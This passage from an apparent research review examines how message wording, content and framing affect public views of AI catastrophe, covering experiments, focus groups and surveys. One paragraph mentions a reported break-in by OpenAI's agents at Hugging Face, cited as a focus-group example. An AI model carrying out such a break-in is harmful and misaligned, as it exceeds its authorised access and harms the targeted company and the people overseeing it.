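Many critics object to anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as if it were a person that thinks or decides. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such language on Americans recruited online. Each person read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. What nobody fully understands about the models is "how they think" in one version of the text and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants answered questions before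 and after reading, and 815 passed a reading test.

The team analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is small or absent, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect one. When the team combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, however, the inconclusive results included the one most relevant to catastrophe, whether humans might lose control of AI.

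Another 97 of the 815 instead read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about severe dangers. Their opinion of AI's effect on society got worse, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. They also had less faith that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the evidence on whether they became more worried about loss of control was again inconclusive.

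This part of the experiment only compared the same people before and after. The questions on testing and on loss of control also differed between the two surveys, and everybody got them in the same order, so the questions could explain part of any change. The result on society is more secure. Overall, the experiment supports the prediction that wording has little immediate effect and gives weaker support to the idea that content has more.

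The length of the message probably matters too. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some people a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55 per cent in that group and 58 per cent among people who read no such statement.

Explaining how AI differs from a person may still help, despite these results. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute guide for advocates, recommends starting with how AI works and explicitly separating it from human thinking. Hou and colleagues' experiment didn't test this advice, because their plain version avoided human-sounding words but didn't teach readers how AI differs from a person.

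### Messages chosen to mobilize people

Germans' views of nanotechnology depended on how close a product came to their bodies. AI risk messages about harms that people can picture in their own lives should therefore move them more than messages about extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found this in a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Their stated aim was to mobilize the public to demand policies that reduce AI risks, so they looked for messages that would make people act rather than help them understand the danger. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

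Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they did somewhat better among people aged 18 to 24. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people don't reject every message about catastrophe.

This evidence supports the prediction about what people find compelling, but not yet about what they do. The method also shows only how messages compare with one another. If the best message would persuade 20 readers in 100 to sign a petition and the worst 15, the worst could come last in nearly every set and still be three-quarters as effective as the best. With three messages per theme, one bad sentence can make a whole theme do badly, as a line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. In the team's focus groups, people who cared a great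 deal about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

For the mental-models method, the bigger problem is that a compelling fact may be irrelevant to the decision. A message about chatbots and children might make a voter more likely to support a law on automated AI research, but the voter would learn little from it that helps them judge the law.

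Extinction messages may also have done badly because they lacked a real event as an example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In the second, it described the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, hearing about it made the danger seem real instead of conjectural.

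Engagious is a consultancy looking for a persuasive script, and it doesn't say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. That admission may be why participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The break-in may well have made the difference, but only an experiment that changed the break-in alone could show that it did.

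### Whether balanced information divides people

After Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a balanced text on nanotechnology, people with different values disagreed about it more. If AI follows the same pattern, balanced information about AI catastrophe would also widen disagreement between people with different values. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving such information to some people but not others and comparing how far each group divides by politics or values.

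Surveys suggest that the public is not much divided over AI yet. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and called AI "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarizing, focusing on its economic effects.

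This doesn't contradict the prediction, because Americans who had not read the nanotechnology text were hardly divided either. People have been reading about AI for years, but much of what they have read concerns chatbots and jobs. They may still react to catastrophe as something new, so information about it could still divide them.

The closest thing to a test is a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States balanced summaries of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing and warfare. People on the left and right then wanted much the same kind of regulation. Since everyone saw the summaries, the survey can't show whether they made people more or less divided. The summaries also did not cover catastrophe, and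 a left–right scale could miss a split between individualists and communitarians, which was the main one in the nanotechnology experiment.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of messenger could divide people even if the facts don't. Engagious found that warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates, although advocates use it constantly. Cultural cognition is one possible explanation, but readers may also reasonably wonder why the head of a company would keep building something so dangerous.

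### Weighing policies side by side

In the Pittsburgh studies, people who compared carbon capture with its alternatives accepted it but didn't much like it. If this finding carries over to AI, people would also judge AI policies differently if they saw the alternatives and what each would cost.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to have people compare policies. Each participant saw two invented proposals at a time and chose one. The proposals differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This randomization let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

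Safety mattered most to respondents, who chose proposals that put it first roughly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for proposals that put innovation first. The preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong and varied by country. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Even the less popular features were rated above the midpoint, so most people seemed to prefer almost any regulation to none.

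Lundgren and Tallberg's participants did compare options, but they saw only short descriptions, with no estimates of how much each proposal would improve safety or reduce innovation. Participants in the Pittsburgh studies saw how each mix would affect electricity bills, health and land. This is the most important difference, because people can easily prefer safety when they aren't shown what they would give up for it. The Australian survey question about a ten-year delay gave figures for both sides, but it covered only one policy. There is therefore no evidence on whether comparing the consequences of several policies would change people's minds about AI catastrophe.

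Researchers can write the fact sheets for such a study even when experts disagree widely about the total risk, because those experts can still agree on which policy reduces it more. In the invented example of the six links, expert A put the chance of the whole route to catastrophe at about 13 per cent and expert B put it at 0.16 per cent. Suppose both think that one law would halve the chance of one of the disputed links and that another would cut it by a quarter. Both would then rank the first law higher, though A would expect it to remove 6.5 percentage points of risk and B would expect it to remove 0.08. A fact sheet could give both figures.

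This would not work for a policy if experts disagree about whether it would help or harm. If some experts think that slowing AI research in one country would make the world safer, and others think it would give the lead to a more reckless country, no ranking will satisfy both groups. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's groups raised this objection themselves, citing China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement. The list of options would have to include such an agreement.
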